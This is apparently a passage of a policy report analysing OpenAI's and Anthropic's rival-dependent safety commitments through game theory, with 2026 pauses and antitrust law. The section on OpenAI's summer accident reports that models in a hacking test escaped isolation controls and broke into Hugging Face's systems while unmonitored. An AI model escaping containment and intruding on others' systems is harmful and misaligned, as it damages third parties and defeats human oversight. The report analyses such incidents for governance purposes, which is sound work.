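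## What AI developers have written and done

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published commitments that depend on what their rivals do. Neither company threatens to abandon safeguards permanently or sets a date for restoring relaxed ones. A rival could work out from these documents how each company might respond to a lapse, but not how long the response would last.

### OpenAI's clause

Section 4.3 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, titled "Marginal risk", applies when another company develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI uses High for capabilities that significantly increase existing ways of causing severe harm and Critical for those that create new ones. It tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research.

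If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that a rival has developed or released a model with dangerous capabilities without comparable safeguards, it "could adjust" the safeguards it requires in that capability area. It may do so only if it judges that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledges the change publicly, and keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, sharing information to support that claim.

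The word "could" makes the response optional, as does "may" in OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). An optional punishment deters less. If B thinks there is an even chance that A will punish it, B's expected loss halves. At δ = 0.9, a four-quarter phase would still deter B, because the expected loss of 3.1 exceeds the gain of 2, but a two-quarter phase, with an expected loss of 1.7, would not.

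The clause usefully limits any relaxation to the area of risk where the rival lapsed, so a rival that drops its cybersecurity safeguards gives OpenAI no grounds to weaken its filters against biological weapons. The sugar refiners similarly limited their relaxation to the territory where the cheating took place.

"Rigorously confirm" is a strict standard of evidence, which makes false alarms rare but takes time to meet. The clause also covers systems that a rival has developed but not released, which OpenAI could hardly ever confirm from outside. The later OpenAI responds, the longer the punishment must last to deter a lapse.

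The third condition limits how severe the punishment can be, so any punishment phase would have to last longer. It may also be the only hint of when the phase would end. Suppose safeguards are scored from 0 to 100, where 100 is the level OpenAI normally requires, and B drops to 40. OpenAI may then drop to 45, say. If B later returns to 100, OpenAI at 45 is no longer more protective than B, so it has to raise its safeguards too. On this reading, B's return ends the relaxation. But the condition may apply only on the day OpenAI relaxes its safeguards, in which case OpenAI would not have to raise them again.

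The same condition limits the harm from a false alarm. Suppose OpenAI wrongly concludes that B is at 60 and lowers its own safeguards to 65, and B has an identical clause. B can then go down to 70 but not below 65, and OpenAI has no grounds for a second cut because B is now more protective. Under grim trigger or a finite phase, both would have dropped all their safeguards. Real safeguards don't fit on a single scale, though. A company with better filters and worse security than its rival could probably argue that it was either more or less protective, whichever suited it.

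OpenAI makes all of these judgements itself. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal leaders, makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI promises to acknowledge the adjustment but does not promise to publish its evidence that a rival lapsed. That evidence matters because a developer can gain from falsely accusing a rival.

A rival's conduct may also affect OpenAI's safeguards less visibly, through section 4.2 of the Framework, which lists what the advisory group considers when it decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The list includes the baseline risk from other companies' models and any public evidence of their safeguards. A rival's lapse could therefore make weaker safeguards look sufficient in an ordinary review, to which the three conditions of section 4.3 don't obviously apply.

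### Whether the clause survives

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would change the Framework. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it describes new requirements for monitoring, alignment and security, and promises to "evolve" the Framework to bring them together, but doesn't mention section 4.3. Constantin reported the change as a rewrite of a document that no longer fitted the systems OpenAI was building.

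Two weeks later, OpenAI rated its Astra model Critical under the existing Framework and linked to the April 2025 announcement. On September 28, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still "working on a framework" to codify its new training practices. The clause was therefore still part of OpenAI's published policy in September, but it is unclear from these announcements whether the rewrite will keep it.

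Plans without dates can also slip. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the Framework before any of its models reached Critical, but Astra reached that level while the 2025 version was still in use.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it uses alongside the Preparedness Framework, would also limit any relaxation. It explains how OpenAI meets California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. In it, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further measures bring the risk down. An adjustment under section 4.3 would not cancel that commitment, although OpenAI also decides what counts as acceptable.

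### Anthropic's three scenarios

Appendix A of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026) contains commitments that depend on competitors. They mostly concern what Anthropic calls highly capable models, which are roughly those that could replace all of its research staff at competitive cost or that dramatically speed up AI progress by automating research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | When the promise stops applying |
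|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay development and deployment as needed | When it no longer believes that it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To match or exceed those competitors' protection, and to delay as needed | Not stated, but presumably when the evidence no longer covers every competitor |
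| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has adopted a much better protection, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay | Not stated |

All three depend on what competitors are doing now, so this rule is state-dependent. Under OpenAI's clause, the company starts with full safeguards and may lower them if a rival behaves badly, whereas Anthropic takes on extra duties if its rivals behave well.

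This difference determines what happens when it is unclear whether rivals have adequate safeguards. Suppose four rivals all do, and Anthropic has an 80% chance of finding strong evidence of this for each. It would have strong evidence about all four only 41% of the time, so its promise to match them usually wouldn't bind, even though nobody had lapsed. If OpenAI had a 5% chance of wrongly confirming a lapse by each of the same four, it would have no grounds to relax 81% of the time. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its judgement.

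Punishment that lasts only as long as the lapse usually deters too little. Anthropic's demand for strong evidence could unintentionally solve this problem. Suppose B lapses for one quarter and then restores its safeguards, but A needs another quarter of observation to be convinced. If A's safeguards stay relaxed during that quarter, B complies alone and gets 0 instead of 3. At δ = 0.9, that loss is worth 2.7 when B decides whether to lapse, which is more than the 2 it would gain. A one-quarter wait deters any rival whose δ is at least 0.67, and it works much like the penance that Farrell and Maskin proposed. But Anthropic would only be free to relax its safeguards during the wait and hasn't promised to do so, so B can't be sure it would suffer the loss.

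Some of Anthropic's safeguards don't depend on rivals. Its main table separates its own plans, which it expects to carry out whatever other companies do, from recommendations for the whole industry. Its own plans include filters against chemical and biological weapons, which it promises to keep at least as robust over time. Its conditional commitments are mostly about delaying development and deployment. This division resembles the Vienna Convention's distinction between disarmament treaties and humanitarian rules.

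Anthropic recommends that, at the highest capability level, developers protect their model weights against the strongest attackers who aren't bound by a credible safety regime. Companies inside such a regime would not have to treat each other as threats, but if a rival left it, the recommended security would increase, not decrease.

Google DeepMind wrote in the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It gave no trigger, standard of evidence or end date.

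### What would make them a grim trigger or a finite phase

OpenAI could turn section 4.3 into a grim trigger by replacing "could" with "will" and adding one sentence: "Once we have lowered a requirement under this section, we will not restore it." For a finite punishment phase, the added sentence would instead be: "The requirement returns in full four quarters after we lower it, whatever the other developer has done by then."

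Either sentence would conflict with the third condition, because both rules keep A relaxed for a while after B has restored its safeguards, leaving A less protective than B during that time. OpenAI would have to drop the condition or state that it applies only on the day of the adjustment. The first condition would also weaken the threat. OpenAI could carry it out only when doing so added no meaningful risk, so B can expect to escape punishment whenever OpenAI's model is the stronger.

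The change would be larger for Anthropic. The grim version of its second scenario might be: "If any competitor stops meeting this standard, this commitment ends, even if the competitor later meets it again." The finite version would suspend the commitment for four quarters, then make it binding again without fresh evidence about competitors. This would reverse the burden of proof, because Anthropic would have to match safeguards it could not yet see and risk complying alone for a quarter.

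| | OpenAI, section 4.3 | Anthropic, second scenario | Grim trigger | Finite phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What starts it | A confirmed lapse | Loss of strong evidence about any one competitor | A lapse | A lapse |
| What follows | OpenAI may lower safeguards in one area | Anthropic is no longer bound to match | Safeguards end | Safeguards drop for k quarters |
| What ends it | Possibly the rival's return | Strong evidence about all competitors | Nothing | The date |

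An end date would also have to stay in place when the policy is revised. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February 24 and July 8, 2026. Its board approves changes in consultation with the company's Long Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, and Anthropic only has to publish a new version by the day it takes effect. If a one-year phase had begun with the first of these versions, any of the next four could have removed its end date. A developer could prevent this by promising that no change to a punishment phase takes effect until the phase is over.

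### Reasons and objections

OpenAI reasons that a rival's unguarded model raises the risk to the world whatever OpenAI does, which limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. This reasoning is sound for misuse filters when the rival's model is about as capable as OpenAI's, but not for safeguards against a misaligned model. The test of a "meaningful" increase in risk also applies to only one developer at a time. If five developers each relax their safeguards in a way that raises the risk by 4%, each may judge its own increase too small to be meaningful, but together they raise the risk by about 22%.

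Anthropic says its earlier policy committed it to reduce the risk from its models to acceptable levels whatever its rivals did. It replaced that policy with its current one in February 2026 because it saw a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, Anthropic argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

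According to The Next Web, a November 2026 statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and its organisers cited the company's February decision to drop unilateral commitments to pause. The objection has some force even if Anthropic is right about the collective action problem. A company that expects rivals to lapse can announce a conditional rule and wait until one does, but Anthropic changed its commitment before any rival had done what it feared. The theory does not support punishing in advance, because a rival that loses the benefit of the company's restraint whatever it does has no reason to hold back.

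Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause alone in any circumstances it thinks appropriate, and its policy also says it would strongly consider pausing even where Appendix A doesn't apply. A rival learns little from this, because any company has the same freedom, and Anthropic's later conduct is better evidence.

OpenAI treats relaxing safeguards as an adjustment to a world that has already become more dangerous, and neither it nor Anthropic presents relaxation as a deterrent. Anthropic comes closer to using incentives when it writes that commitments like its own may help avoid a race to the bottom if other developers also invest in showing that they are safe. This incentive is a reward, because a rival that demonstrates good safeguards can expect Anthropic to match them.

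### Relaxations and pauses in 2026

Any open use of section 4.3 would leave a record, because OpenAI has to acknowledge the adjustment. Its announcements about Astra instead describe delays to parts of the model's development and release while OpenAI strengthened protections against cyber misuse and unauthorised actions by the model.

Anthropic's February change is the closest example of a permanent relaxation. Anthropic weakened a commitment, set no date for restoring it, and hasn't restored it in any of the four revisions up to July. The change didn't necessarily weaken the safeguards in use at the time, but a rival trying to predict Anthropic's conduct would care about both the commitment and the safeguards.

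OpenAI's accident in the summer shows how hard either rule would be to apply. During an internal test of hacking ability, its models escaped the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI explains in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that it was running the models with reduced safeguards to measure the full risk. Constantin reports that OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated the model's abilities.

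A rival could reasonably have called this a lapse. Under grim trigger, it would have dropped its own safeguards permanently, and under a four-quarter punishment phase it would have gone without them well into 2027. Yet within weeks OpenAI had isolated its research systems more strictly and made monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs. A long punishment does the most harm for the least benefit when the lapse is an accident that the offender repairs quickly. A rule like Anthropic's would have handled this case better, provided that rivals could see the repairs.

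OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes how the company also paused some work in September. Dario Amodei's November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* describes similar steps that Anthropic took in the autumn.

| Step | Reason | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models meant for release, summer 2026 | The Hugging Face incident and early evidence about Astra | After two weeks |
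| OpenAI holds back its largest planned run of this training, August 2026 | The same | When it has more evidence that its models are aligned |
| OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models, September 20 | A research model gained limited internet access | October 1 |
| Anthropic delays pretraining of its next model, November 2026 | To improve security and alignment, with no incident behind it | After at least six weeks, in January |
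| Anthropic pauses general release of new frontier models | Misuse filters need improvement | When the filters are better |
| Anthropic waits before using each new frontier model for capabilities research | An experiment | After 14 days |

These steps show that large developers can stop profitable work and later resume it, though at substantial expense. OpenAI wrote that its new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Fortune also reported that the company paused some training in response to the Hugging Face incident. But all of these steps tightened safeguards, and none was a response to a rival's lapse.

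The six steps are also weaker evidence about end dates than they look. OpenAI reported its two-week pause in the past tense, so the announcement doesn't show that it had committed to a date beforehand. Anthropic's January date is a minimum and has not arrived yet. Two of the steps end when a company is satisfied with its own progress. The 14-day wait is the closest to a finite phase, since it has a fixed length and ends automatically.

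The direction of the change matters even more. A company ending a pause returns to work it wants to do, and its rivals' behaviour hardly affects the decision. At the end of a punishment phase, A has to resume burdensome safeguards without knowing whether B will do the same. A company can therefore reliably end its pauses and still fail to reinstate its safeguards.

Anthropic's first policy required it to evaluate its models every three months. In October 2024, the company disclosed that it had finished its latest evaluations three days late to allow better testing. It judged the risk minimal and extended the interval to six months. The delay was trivial and Anthropic was open about it, but the company changed a deadline that conflicted with its work, and the same could happen on the day that safeguards are due to return.

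### The White House Accord and antitrust law

A shared agreement could define a lapse and set the length of the response, which neither company's policy does. But Gan points out that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence sets no penalties. If one of its six signatories broke it, the other five would each have to decide whether to keep complying, with no agreed rule for when to stop retaliating.

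If the six tried to write such a rule themselves, they would run into antitrust law. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A company may decide on its own to delay a release or pay for monitoring, but competitors that agree to do so limit what customers can buy and raise its cost, whatever their motives.

The punishment would make the agreement look worse to a court. While A and B have their safeguards relaxed, they compete harder, with cheaper products and earlier releases. The punishment phase would resemble the railroads' price wars, which competitors used to hold each other to a bargain. It would also be evidence that a bargain existed, which is often the hardest thing for a plaintiff to prove.

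A finite phase is more exposed to this than grim trigger. It works well only if the developers agree on whether a lapse took place, count from the same date and restore the same safeguards on the same day. To settle those points, competitors have to discuss when each will release its products and under what restrictions. A developer can carry out grim trigger without speaking to anyone, because there is no end date to agree on.

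The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI on September 18, 2026, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover talks about safety. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that safety work need not wait for one. If public statements of support are enough to bring a lawsuit, a joint schedule for relaxing and reinstating safeguards would very likely bring one too, though the subscribers may not win.

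A safety motive may not be a defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. Courts are more lenient towards technical standards, whose benefits they weigh against the harm to competition. A shared test for misuse filters would probably count as a technical standard, but an agreed delay before release looks more like a limit on output.

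The government's approval does not make an agreement legal either. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies that had propped up prices could not rely on the knowledge or tacit approval of federal officials. The signatories would be in a similar position if they added a punishment phase to the accord without a law authorizing it.

A developer can reduce the legal risk by publishing its own rule without consulting anyone. Developer A could announce that it will relax two named safeguards for four quarters after an independent auditor finds a lapse, and developer B would learn of the rule from the public announcement. Even then, if several developers published rules with the same duration and starting point within a few weeks, a plaintiff would ask whether they had coordinated.

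In its policy paper, OpenAI favours combining collective action among the leading developers with government measures that help them monitor one another and coordinate. For a punishment phase, the most useful measure would be a regulator with legal authority to rule on whether a lapse occurred and to publish the response's start and end dates. Both sides could then accept those dates without having to negotiate them.
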